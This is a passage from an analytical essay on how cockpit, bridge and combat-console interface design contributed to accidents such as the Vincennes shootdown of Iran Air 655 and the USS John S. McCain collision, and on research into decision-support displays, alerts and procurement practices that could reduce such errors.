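A mode is a state of a machine that changes what its controls do or what its readings mean. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current one. These errors are easiest to make when the mode is hidden or shown only by a small word in the corner of a screen. In 2013, an Asiana Airlines flight crashed while approaching San Francisco, killing three people. The pilot had switched off the autopilot and wrongly believed that the automatic throttle was still holding the aircraft's speed. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, both pilots turned their attention elsewhere and missed the rapid loss of speed.

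Some controls also make it easy to change a setting by accident. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change a setting. *Machine Failing*, which quotes him, adds that drones have crashed because buttons for different settings looked too much alike.

A display can mislead in other ways even when its data is correct:

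- It may not show how old the data is. A map can draw a position that arrived a minute ago just as sharply as one from the last second. On Gettysburg, old IFF replies stayed on the display.
- It may not show a trend. "9,800 feet" doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, so the operator has to remember the previous figure. With 20 aircraft on the screen, that means remembering 20 heights.
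- The same label may mean different things on different systems. A latitude of 31.50 could mean 31 and a half degrees on one and 31 degrees 50 minutes on another. The two places are 37 kilometres apart.
- Alerts may have no order of importance. If a console lists them as they arrive, a missile warning may come after 11 messages about low batteries and radio faults. At 5 seconds each, the operator needs 55 seconds to reach it.
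- A value may reset silently. An operator sets a radar display to show slow objects, the software restarts, and the display hides them again. The screen then looks reassuringly empty.

### USS Vincennes and the airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was on a routine flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

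The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter, although its transponder was sending an ordinary civilian code. The identification supervisor was also using a separate IFF indicator, which read replies only from an area the operator had chosen. He had placed that area over Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off. When he selected the airliner's track, its symbol moved toward the ship, but the area stayed over Bandar Abbas. He didn't change the setting for almost 90 seconds, in which time an aircraft flying at 300 knots covers about 14 kilometres.

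The indicator then briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators thought it could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because unusual atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals farther than normal. The supervisor took the code for the airliner's reply and announced a possible F-14. Another operator then attached an F-14 label to the track on the large screens.

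The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. Each console could show the plane's height as a number, but the large screens used by the captain and his advisers couldn't show current height. The system also had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, told *Machine Failing* that he had argued for one until he was screaming at his boss.

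Several crew members later remembered heights that differed widely from those the ship had recorded:

| Airliner's distance from Vincennes | Height on the ship's tapes | Height one operator recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 46 km | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 28 km | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 19 km | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Captain Will Rogers had set his screen to follow the gunboats, so he relied on what others told him about the aircraft. He learned of it less than four minutes before he decided to fire. In the last 20 to 30 seconds, the tactical information coordinator, who shared track information with other units, reported over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. Rogers heard that an F-14 was descending, speeding up toward his ship and not answering radio warnings. He turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner about 40 seconds later.

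### Where the false descent may have come from

Nobody has established why the crew believed that the airliner was descending. Investigators suggested that the coordinator or those listening had confused range with altitude. Range falls as an aircraft approaches, so someone who hears "12, 11, 10" may think it has dropped from 12,000 to 10,000 feet when it has only come two nautical miles closer. Consistent with this explanation, the coordinator remembered the aircraft being 10 miles away at 10,000 feet when the missiles were launched, although it was actually at almost 13,000 feet.

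Another explanation involves the track number, which ships on a data link use to refer to the same aircraft. Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474. The frigate USS Sides reported it as 4131, and the computer on Vincennes switched to that number. About three minutes later, the British ship HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator who entered the old number would now see the friendly aircraft's height and speed instead of the airliner's. *Machine Failing* reports, based on a later reconstruction by the Navy officer Kristen Dotterway, that the friendly aircraft was landing on a carrier, so its height would have been falling.

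The tapes give this idea some support. Within about a minute of Manchester's message, somebody at a console on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds. That friendly aircraft was at 11,900 feet, while the airliner was between about 8,000 and 10,000. One operator later said that at about that time the airliner had reached 12,000 feet and then begun to descend. If he saw or heard the friendly aircraft's height and then the airliner's, two accurate readings would have looked like one aircraft descending.

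The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that somebody used the number 4474 by mistake. The readout for 4474 also gave a distance of 110 miles, which should have been a warning, and the coordinator remembered that the airliner's number had changed. The official investigation concluded that nobody had mixed up the tracks, on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out this mistake.

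### How much the displays on Vincennes explain

The false reading persisted well after the engagement. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate" reports that Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior military officer, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet.

Human and command failures were also important. Rogers's adviser on air defence had the correct height on a readout in front of him but did not check it, perhaps partly because he was also responsible for talking to headquarters by radio. The officer coordinating the ship's own air defence had learned the job only through practice on board. In the last minute, he repeatedly pressed "assign" and "engage" and got the message "select weapon". The crew expected an attack around the 4 July holiday and knew that F-14s had moved to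 Bandar Abbas. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks.

Navy medical experts proposed that stressed crew members had unconsciously made the evidence fit the attack they expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". *Machine Failing* reports that later researchers put more weight on information overload and clumsy displays. Both explanations could be right, because an operator who has to work out a trend from remembered numbers can more easily misremember them to match what they expected.

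The crew of Sides, who tracked the same airliner, offer a rough comparison. One officer there noted the aircraft's height as 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. But Sides was about 33 kilometres away, wasn't in the gunfight, and didn't have the aircraft coming straight toward it, so its crew had an easier decision to make regardless of what their screens looked like.

Investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. General George Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact closing on the ship, but he recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The Pentagon planned no discipline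 and said it would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

An arrow beside the airliner's symbol would probably have prevented the false report. It might not have saved the airliner, because the F-14 label came from a different instrument and Rogers had other reasons to fear an attack. He was also fighting gunboats, at one point inside Iranian waters, so close to an active airport that his radar's long range gave him little extra time to identify aircraft taking off.

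### A GPS receiver after a battery change

On 5 December 2001, an American air controller was directing strikes on Taliban positions near Kandahar, Afghanistan, when a satellite-guided bomb from a B-52 landed on his own group. It killed three US soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies.

The usual explanation comes from a defence official who spoke anonymously to The Washington Post in March 2002, so it is less certain than the findings on the two ships. By this account, the controller had a handheld GPS receiver that could show either its own position or the calculated position of a target. He had already given a Navy fighter the Taliban's position in degrees, minutes and seconds. The B-52 crew needed decimal degrees, so he repeated the calculation. The battery then died, and when he replaced it, the receiver showed its own coordinates. He mistook these for the Taliban's position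 and sent them to the bomber.

The controller's coordinates and the target's would have looked much alike. If the controller was at latitude 31.800 and the target was 2 kilometres to the north, the target's latitude would be 31.818, which differs only in the last two digits. In the format he had used for the fighter, the target's latitude would be 31°49′5″, so a quick look at his earlier figures wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

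The official called it a training problem and said people need to know how their equipment works. Training could have helped, since a controller who knew about the reset would have looked for it. Procedures could have helped too, because a bomber crew that compared the target with a separate report of the controller's position would have found that the two were the same.

Training is a weak defence against a receiver that goes back to displaying its own position after its battery runs out. That default is sensible for a device soldiers mostly use to find out where they are. It becomes dangerous when someone is using the receiver to choose where a bomb will fall, because that person has to remember an unusual rule, possibly under fire, every time a battery runs out. Unless the screen clearly distinguishes the receiver's position from the target's, a single lapse can direct the bomb onto the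 operator's own position.

### USS John S. McCain: steering from the wrong station

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), examined the touch-screen controls on the destroyer's bridge and the crew who used them. The Navy had installed the screens in 2016, according to the safety consultant Paradies (2019).

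Sailors could control the steering and engines from either of two stations, the helm and the lee helm. Just before the accident, the helmsman was having trouble holding course and adjusting speed at the same time. The captain decided that the helmsman would only steer and a sailor at the lee helm would handle the throttles. During the transfer, somebody transferred the steering as well. Both people working the controls said they had been trying to transfer only the throttles.

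For a while, each station controlled something different from what the captain had wanted:

| Control | Where the captain wanted it | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Helm | Lee helm |
| Left throttle | Lee helm | Lee helm |
| Right throttle | Lee helm | Helm |

Control of the steering moved to another station at 05:20:39, according to the timeline in Professional Mariner. The helmsman found that the ship no longer responded and reported a loss of steering. The NTSB concluded that steering was available throughout, but from the other station.

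The crew then tried to slow down. The sailor at the lee helm reduced the left throttle, but the right throttle was still controlled from the helm and did not change. The uneven thrust turned the ship left, toward the tanker. A brief order for left rudder from a backup steering station near the stern added to the turn. The crew regained proper control of steering and both throttles about three minutes after the report of lost steering, too late to prevent the collision at about 05:24. At its original speed of 18 knots, McCain would have covered about 1.9 kilometres between the transfer of steering control and the collision.

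The accidental transfer was possible because the steering system was in "backup manual" mode, which let another station take control without the helmsman giving it up. This mode lacked the safeguard that the computer-assisted modes had against such transfers, although the word "manual" may suggest a simpler and safer setting.

The screens also hid the problem with the throttles. The NTSB, quoted in Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision between warship USS John S McCain and chemical tanker Alnic MC*, noted that touch screens lack the feel and visible position of mechanical throttles. With two metal levers side by side, a sailor can feel that only one has moved. The NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen system increased the likelihood of the errors that led to the collision.

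### Training and oversight on McCain

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's weak oversight of the ship, rather than the design. That oversight had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The NTSB listed as contributing factors the use of backup manual mode, the crew's loss of situation awareness, and their failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, which included warning nearby ships by radio. It also examined crew fatigue as a safety issue.

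The evidence for a training failure is strong. Sailors could qualify for the job without showing they knew how to transfer steering and engine control between stations. The bridge team had about three minutes to work out what had happened, far longer than the crew of Vincennes had after the first report of a descent. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports the NTSB's finding that they could still have avoided the collision half a minute before impact. The captain's decision to rearrange the controls in heavy traffic also left them little room for mistakes. He later pleaded guilty to negligence.

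gCaptain points out that crews had also used the same type of bridge system for years without a major accident, which suggests that the design alone was unlikely to cause a collision. This record isn't good evidence that the design was safe, because gCaptain also found that sailors understood the system poorly and had learned to work around it. An accidental transfer of control on an empty sea might cause only a few minutes of confusion, and the crew might not report it.

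Better training would probably have prevented this collision, and so would a system that always required the helmsman to release the steering. The Navy announced in 2019 that it would replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones.

### Carrying habits from one system to another

Skilled operators often work from habit instead of reading every label, which saves time but can cause errors when they move to different equipment. Some of the sailors on McCain's bridge were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, whose steering controls worked differently, and the Navy found that their training had not made up for the difference. The Asiana pilot was an experienced Airbus captain who was learning to fly a Boeing 777. Old habits may have contributed to both accidents, but their effect is hard to separate from that of not knowing the new system.

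The Navy's review of the McCain collision, as quoted in *Machine Failing*, criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on people proficient with older equipment. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared how Airbus and Boeing design their cockpits. They found that each approach has its own risks and that an interface can cause even highly trained pilots to make mistakes. They recommend keeping designs consistent and explaining any departure to people who know the older version.

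An operator running several systems may switch between interfaces several times a minute. If yellow means "unidentified" on one screen and "data more than 30 seconds old" on the next, the operator has to remember which screen they are looking at to interpret the colour.

Modes multiply as well. If each of five systems has three modes, there are

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

possible combinations. A crew will practise only a few of them, and an unfamiliar one may appear for the first time when something has already gone wrong.

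### Comparing screens from memory

Checking one system against another is harder when they are on separate screens, because the operator has to compare one reading with the memory of another. Suppose an operator reads an aircraft's height as 6,000 feet, deals with something else for 20 seconds, and then sees 7,000 feet on another console. The readings can both be right if the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, but at least one is wrong if it is flying level. Without a trend or a time beside each number, the operator can't tell whether the aircraft has climbed or the systems disagree. Two systems that disagree can also seem to agree, if the aircraft climbs or descends by the difference between them before the operator looks at the second screen.

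The number of pairs of screens to compare grows faster than the number of screens, from 6 pairs with four screens to 28 with eight. Nobody checks every pair, so the operator has to guess which disagreement between screens would matter. After visiting a mock-up of the Aegis displays, Crowe recommended putting vital information on the large screens so that the captain and his advisers would not have to keep shifting their attention between displays.

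On Vincennes, "IFF replies" meant different things on the main consoles and on the separate IFF indicator. The consoles showed only replies that the computer had matched to a track, while the indicator showed any reply from the chosen area. After hearing about the military code, the tactical information coordinator checked the airliner again and got only a civilian code. By then, the military code had disappeared from the indicator, so he couldn't compare the two readings. He remained convinced that the aircraft was an F-14.

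## Interface designs that help, and how well they have been tested

Designers have remedies for most of the display faults in these accidents, some as simple as an arrow beside a number. How much each one helps is less clear, because most of the experiments used students or civilians. The best test with experienced naval officers compared a whole set of new displays with the old ones, so its results can't be attributed to any one display. Every remedy also has a drawback for the operator, usually that it takes up time, attention or screen space.

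### The displays that followed Vincennes

The US Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research program in response to the Vincennes shootdown. Its researchers first tested experienced crews on simulated contacts near a coast. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first judgment of a contact regardless of what they learned later. Some of these errors resemble what happened on Vincennes, which suggests that its crew was not unusually careless.

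Part of the problem is how much an officer has to remember. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) estimate in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that an officer with all the data on one contact would use about twelve variables to judge it. Two or three are rarely enough. For example, officers generally don't consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and worry more about one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between. At twelve variables each, an officer with five doubtful contacts could have to keep track of 60 values.

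The prototype that came out of this work was for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe its six parts:

- A summary gives the selected contact's current height, speed, course and distance, with clear labels.
- A history graph shows how the contact has moved, along with the range of its weapons and the ship's own.
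- A response manager has a bar for each planned action, such as sending a warning or jamming a radar. The bar shows the earliest and latest points at which the action would work, and a moving pointer shows where the contact is now.
- A "basis for assessment" lists the evidence for and against the software's judgment that the contact is a threat.
- A row of coloured squares shows which readings fit a typical threat and which don't.
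- A list ranks all the contacts by priority and gives the latest alert for each.

Hutchins and colleagues classify most of these as status displays, which show what is known about a situation. A command display tells the user what to do without giving the reasons. An officer who sees only the word "engage" has to infer why, which is hard to do quickly. Officers who tried early versions also wanted access to the raw data before deciding to fire.

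### What eight expert crews did with the displays

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert Navy teams in a simulated combat information centre. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, in a balanced order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous contacts and little time.

Several times in each scenario, the researchers asked the captain and tactical action officer which contacts mattered most, then compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, the teams picked out significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through each scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams were also more likely to defend the ship in good time against imminent threats when they had the prototype.

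The crews also talked less. About a fifth of their messages were attempts to clear up confusion. With the prototype, they sent fewer of these messages about height, speed, radar signals and the overall picture, but not about where a contact was on the map, probably because the map and the prototype were not linked.

These results are good, given that the officers had years of experience with their old displays and only brief practice with the new ones. But none of the planned measures of awareness counted attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, the kind of accident that prompted the program. A display can make a crew act sooner by helping them recognise threats or by making them readier to shoot. The officers chose important contacts better with the new displays, which suggests that they recognised threats better, but a direct count of mistaken attacks would be stronger evidence.

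The prototype also made no difference to how many contacts the crews warned or illuminated with radar. Some of the program's experts argued that commanders with a clearer picture might reasonably hold back from such provocative steps, but the displays may not have affected these decisions.

The researchers also lacked the resources to test the six parts separately. Officers disliked the coloured squares, so the next version dropped them. It also added a map and an arrow showing whether a contact was climbing, descending or level. Vincennes had lacked such an arrow. The published results are for the earlier version, so they don't measure the benefit of the later one.

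### Showing the case against a label

The "basis for assessment" display is the part of TADMUS most directly aimed at false certainty. It separately lists the evidence for a label, the evidence against it and the assumptions an officer must make to accept it. If calling an aircraft a threat requires assuming that it is armed, the commander can see that assumption and perhaps send a friendly fighter to check.

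Some older evidence supports this approach. Hutchins and colleagues cite Tolcott and Marvin's 1988 study of Army intelligence analysts, in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy locations could reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The TADMUS officers also rated the display highly as a way to avoid attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft.

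The officers mostly looked at the summary, history graph and response manager, but said the lists helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time. A crew with 13 seconds to decide won't read three lists. Their display should show the most important piece of contrary evidence beside the contact's symbol and the rest on request.

A targeting cell has more time, so the full lists suit it better. The lists could have shown the playground at Minab alongside the database entry. But the TADMUS software could only choose among conclusions its designers had defined in advance. A targeting program that compares "barracks" with "command post" will not list evidence for a school unless "school" is one of its options.

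### Ranking alerts, and checking whether anyone has seen them

Putting an urgent alert first is the simplest way to stop it from getting lost. The refined TADMUS display has a row of buttons for the most important contacts, with the highest priority on the left. When priorities change, the buttons move, which draws attention to the change. Each alert shows how long ago it arrived, so the officer doesn't have to work that out from the arrival time.

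Grouping messages helps too. In the earlier example of a missile warning stuck behind 11 messages about batteries and radios, ranking would put the warning first, and grouping would reduce the other messages to two lines. But the software could rank a real threat too low, where the operator may never look. Officers in the TADMUS test asked to be able to override the software's priorities, which is sensible if they have time to notice a bad ranking.

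Operators can miss even a well-ranked alert if they are looking elsewhere. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested a system that tracks where the user is looking and gives a cue only if they seem to have missed something. Twenty-five students, most with some military training, used three drones to protect a simulated convoy, working with three large wall screens and a touchscreen table. For example, if a drone was destroyed and the student hadn't looked at the relevant area within 3 seconds, a message appeared below the map.

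The students scored higher on average with the cues. Those who did the first run without cues improved significantly when they got them, while those who started with cues did about equally well in both runs. Jei and colleagues suggest that people may use the cues better once they know the task.

A simpler explanation is that practice also raised scores, and the cues may have helped both groups equally even though only one improved. Suppose practice and the cues each add 10 points to a starting score of 60. Students who start without cues would go from 60 to 80, because they have both advantages in the second run. Students who start with cues would score 70 both times, because practice makes up for losing the cues.

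In interviews, 88 percent of the students said they hadn't noticed the cues, so it's unclear how the cues raised their scores. The cues also had no significant effect on how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption. The eye tracker covered only the main screen and failed to calibrate properly for two students, and it measured only where students looked, not whether they understood what they saw.

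### Explaining what the software is doing

Transparency is the degree to which an interface shows what a system is doing, why, and how certain its outputs are. Jessie Chen, a US Army researcher, and her colleagues divide it into three levels: the system's current plan, the reasons for that plan, and the predicted outcome, including its uncertainty.

Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested these levels in 2016 with people directing several kinds of simulated unmanned vehicles. In each mission, the software recommended a plan and a second choice. Its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. Participants made better choices as the display showed more levels. They did not take longer or report a higher workload, although earlier experiments had found both effects.

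This is encouraging, but the software was wrong in three cases out of eight, which gave people a strong reason to read its explanations. Operators with a very reliable aid have much less reason to read them and may stop. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can help people who are already checking the advice, but not that they will get complacent operators to check it.

Long explanations can also distract people from the task itself. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, gave ten civilians a language model that suggested how to respond to threats at a guarded site. They directed a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. In the busiest runs, 14 threats appeared in ten minutes:

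| Busiest runs | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time looking at the assistant | – | 92 seconds |

Participants with the assistant left about two more threats uninvestigated in each run. They spent 92 seconds, about a fifth of their viewing time, on the assistant. They asked it only about one full question per run, so most of that time went to reading its suggestions. The ship's crew had less than 92 seconds to deal with the slower missile.

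The assistant was usually credible, but it once invented the location of the main entrance and once confirmed extra armed units when there was only one. Price and colleagues acknowledge that its screen was unrefined and full of text, and that the task may have been too simple for advice to help much. The study had only ten participants, none with military experience, so it can't show how a trained staff would use a better design. It is still a good reason to measure what operators stop looking at when they get a new source of advice.

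### Speaking instead of writing

Giving advice aloud is one way to spare operators from reading it. *Impact of Decision-Support Tools on Novice Workload in VR* (Yu, Rowan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 33 people who had little experience of fighting fires on ships. Each led a fire team through four five-minute emergencies in virtual reality. They had to classify the fire, watch for it reigniting, cut off electrical power and monitor four people's air supplies.

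| Guidance | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.75 |
| Text on the headset display | 80.74 |
| Text and speech together | 82.31 |
| Speech only | 86.64 |

Every kind of guidance helped, but speech alone worked better than text alone or speech with text. This fits a well-known theory that people have partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing. The fire already demanded a lot of visual attention, and some participants called the text distracting. Giving the same advice in two forms therefore isn't necessarily safer.

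These results may not carry over to a combat information centre, where officers already listen to several voice circuits. On Gettysburg, a radio call identifying the jet as friendly reportedly went unnoticed in the noise. A spoken aid there would have to be very brief, or it could drown out a person with better information. Yu and colleagues also didn't test wrong advice, which may be harder to check when spoken because the listener can't reread it.

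### Help that changes with workload

Some designers want software to offer more help, or hold back minor alerts, when an operator is overloaded. That requires a reliable sign of overload, which can be hard to find. In the firefighting test, participants scored almost 13 points lower without guidance, but their NASA-TLX ratings, heart rate variability and skin response were about the same in all four conditions. A system that relied on any of these measures to detect overload would not have offered the guidance.

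Yu and colleagues conclude that novices don't realise how much they are struggling, but participants rated the unaided runs as the most difficult on a separate question, which partly contradicts this. Participants may instead have worked equally hard in every condition and achieved more with guidance. Either way, designers can't assume that workload measures show when someone needs help.

Triggers based on missed events, like the one in the convoy experiment, are more direct. Triggers based on the situation, such as the number of nearby contacts, are also more direct. Conklin and colleagues proposed these for submarines but haven't tested them. Both kinds of trigger still need limits, because a display that rearranges itself during an attack may force operators to search for information when they have the least time.

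### Delegating a plan instead of single commands

Operators can also save time by choosing one plan for several robots instead of giving each robot a separate order. If each order takes 6 seconds, ordering ten robots separately takes a minute, whereas choosing a plan for all ten might take 10 seconds. The operator should use some of the 50 seconds saved to check the plan, because selecting the wrong building would send all ten robots to the wrong place.

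The OFFSET swarm commanders used plans, but had to pick robots by hand when the automatic assignment became unreliable. A plan therefore reduces the operator's normal workload but adds a lot of work if it fails. OFFSET didn't compare plans with individual commands under the same conditions, so its results can't show how much time the plans saved.

The response manager in TADMUS is a more cautious version of the same idea. It shows the planned steps and when each would work, but the crew still has to give the order for each one. Designers must also decide how many steps to show. St. John studied this with naval officers trained in air warfare, comparing a generic list of steps for all aircraft with lists tailored to each type. A tailored list is less cluttered, but if the software misidentifies the type of aircraft, the list may leave out a step the crew needs.

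### One combined screen

The TADMUS test at least partly supports combining screens. Officers kept asking where contacts were on the map because selecting a contact on the prototype didn't highlight it there. They wanted the two displays joined, and the next version joined them.

A screen that combines data from several sources can hide disagreements between them. Suppose radar data puts an aircraft at 6,000 feet, while a data link message puts it at 12,000. If the software averages them, the screen shows 9,000 feet, which neither source supports. If it shows only the newer reading, the crew may never learn that the sources disagree. A better display would show both heights and the age of each reading whenever the difference is larger than normal measurement error, and a single height otherwise.

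Showing sources can also crowd the screen. Four sources for each of 30 contacts would add 120 labels, most of which should stay hidden until the operator selects a contact or the sources conflict. Even then, operators may not use the information well, as the gauge experiments showed.

A single fault in a combined screen can also take away everything it shows at once. A ship therefore needs at least one basic display that doesn't rely on the combining software, even if the crew rarely uses it. The crew needs training time to practise with that display, and somebody has to maintain it.

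### Pauses before approval

A deliberate pause makes the operator wait, or answer a question, before approving an action. How much the delay matters depends heavily on the setting. A 5-second pause would use about 7 percent of the 67 seconds available against the slower missile, but 38 percent of the 13 seconds against the faster one. Pausing for a full minute on each of 1,000 fixed targets would add less than 17 hours of work, or 50 minutes per person in a team of 20.

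Extra time probably won't help much by itself. In the chatbot experiment with a 30-second limit, people without the limit were no better at rejecting wrong answers. A pause is more likely to work if the operator has to look for something specific, such as the date of the latest satellite picture or any sign of civilian use. If the check is the same every time, operators will probably learn to click through it.

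Another option is to make operators record their own judgment before they see the software's. The aircraft identification test with West Point cadets did this, but it had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether the order helped. On a warship, this design would also hide a label that the crew may need at once.

A compulsory pause is best suited to strikes on fixed buildings, where waiting usually does little harm. In air defence, a pause makes more sense if it applies only when the evidence conflicts and enough time remains.

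### General guidelines for design

Designers can't run an experiment for every screen, so they also use lists of principles. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew up fourteen from a review of 120 articles. Their recommendations include making important signals easy to tell apart and showing each reading alongside past values and related data. They favour simple numbers and icons for predictable situations, and graphs that stay on the screen for uncertain ones. By that standard, an aircraft's height should be shown as a permanent trace, not just a number.

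Eight practitioners tried the first version of the list on five designs, and 13 others used a revised version to evaluate two technologies each. Their comments led to clearer wording. This kind of test can show whether designers understand the principles, but not whether operators make fewer mistakes with the resulting screens.

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability, transparency and past performance aren't enough to judge AI systems for command, because these systems work with probabilities and are often opaque. He says commanders should instead ask how well the system fits its environment in three respects. Roughly, representational fit is whether the system's picture matches the world, inferential fit is whether it supports sound conclusions, and adaptive fit is whether it can keep up with changing conditions.

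Pfaff's proposal is useful for describing some of the earlier failures. Software that quickly and accurately retrieved the Minab entry would be reliable in a narrow sense, but its information about the building would still be wrong. The Patriot's overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also a poor fit for the war in Iraq. But the proposal is a framework and provides no test results. A program office would still have to turn each kind of fit into a measure, such as the share of target files that match recent pictures.

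### Redesigning one alert

Suppose a cruiser's main screen flashes a red alert: "TRACK 7033. MISSILE 92%. ENGAGE." The contact is 30 kilometres away and approaching at 250 metres per second. It is actually a friendly fighter returning to its carrier, but the crew doesn't know that. A redesigned alert could look like this:

| Part of the alert | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Missile, 92% | Possible missile, not confirmed |
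| Height | 3,000 feet | 3,000 feet, with a downward arrow and a trace of the past two minutes |
| IFF | No reply | No reply. IFF unreliable: 10 of 20 known friendly aircraft also failed to reply |
| Data link | Blank | No messages for 4 minutes: network down |
| Evidence against | None shown | On the planned return route |
| Time left to fire | None shown | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| Suggested action | Engage | Call the aircraft by radio; ask the radar aircraft. Engage remains available |

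The time left follows from the same assumptions as the earlier missile example. The contact would take 108 seconds to come within 3 kilometres of the ship, and the defending missile would take 3 seconds to reach it there.

The IFF line matters most. It lets the crew see that half of friendly replies are getting lost tonight, so a missing reply is very weak evidence that a contact is hostile. They had no way to know this from the original alert.

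This version omits the 92 percent figure because a precise figure is misleading unless tests have shown that the software is well calibrated. It includes the network fault so that nobody mistakes a missing message for evidence of an enemy. A short spoken version could be "Track 7033, possible missile, IFF unreliable." Until somebody selected the contact, the screen would show only the label, the evidence against it, the IFF warning and the time left, to save space.

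If someone presses "engage" while the sources conflict and more than 60 seconds remain, the software requires a second press to confirm that the crew has seen the contrary evidence. With less time left, it skips this step. The 60-second limit is a starting point that a navy would have to adjust for its own weapons and crews.

The contrary evidence in the new alert could also make a crew hesitate too long if the contact were a real missile that happened to follow the return route. To test the alert fairly, researchers would ask experienced crews to use both versions in a simulator, with friendly fighters in some runs and missiles in others. They would count wrongful shots and missed missiles, and time each decision. They should also include runs in which the IFF warning is wrong.

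## How procurement, testing, training and rules shape safe use

To install the redesigned alert on a real cruiser, the US Navy would have to change the Aegis combat system, the IFF equipment and the Link 16 terminals. A different program office buys each of these, with its own contracts, budget, requirements and test schedule. All three offices could deliver what they promised and still give the crew a dangerous console, because each is responsible only for its own equipment.

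### Safe separately, unsafe together

Suppose five offices each buy an aid for the same operator, and each must show that its aid takes up no more than 15 percent of the operator's time. All five aids pass at exactly 15 percent. Together they take up 75 percent of the operator's time, above the 70 percent level at which performance tends to suffer. If a raid doubles the demands of every aid, they need 150 percent of the operator's time. None of the five test reports would show either total.

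Software updates make it hard to test a console that combines systems from several makers. If five makers each update their software four times a year, the console changes about once every 18 days, so a month-long test of the whole console would be out of date before it ended. Ships also install updates at different times. With two versions of each of the five systems in use, the fleet could have 32 (2⁵) combinations. An update can pass its own test and still disrupt another program. For example, if new identification friend or foe (IFF) software sends replies to the display half a second later than before, a display built for the old timing may attach some of them to the wrong aircraft.

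Testing the whole system helps only if the test is hard enough. *Machine Failing* describes a GAO report on Aegis that was published three weeks after the Vincennes shootdown but based on interviews conducted before it. One test site was on land, could not fire missiles and used a different version of the system from the one on ships. In other tests, the threats came from a predictable area, and aircraft left the test area shortly before an attack. Crews could therefore guess when and from where an attack would come, even though noticing an unexpected threat is one of the hardest parts of the job.

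A group exercise is one of the few occasions when a crew uses all its systems together with other ships, and the Navy cut Gettysburg's exercise from ten days to two. Even a full exercise doesn't settle who should act on the results. The captain is responsible for the watch team but depends on the program offices to change the software, and those offices have no authority over the watch.

### Late feedback from users

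Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that the causes of many military software accidents arise years before anyone operates the system. The US military has typically developed software by the "waterfall" method, in which a contractor finishes each stage before starting the next, from requirements through design and programming to testing. Operators mostly give their views during testing, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Yet designers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage, according to a study of military aviation mishaps that Ding cites.

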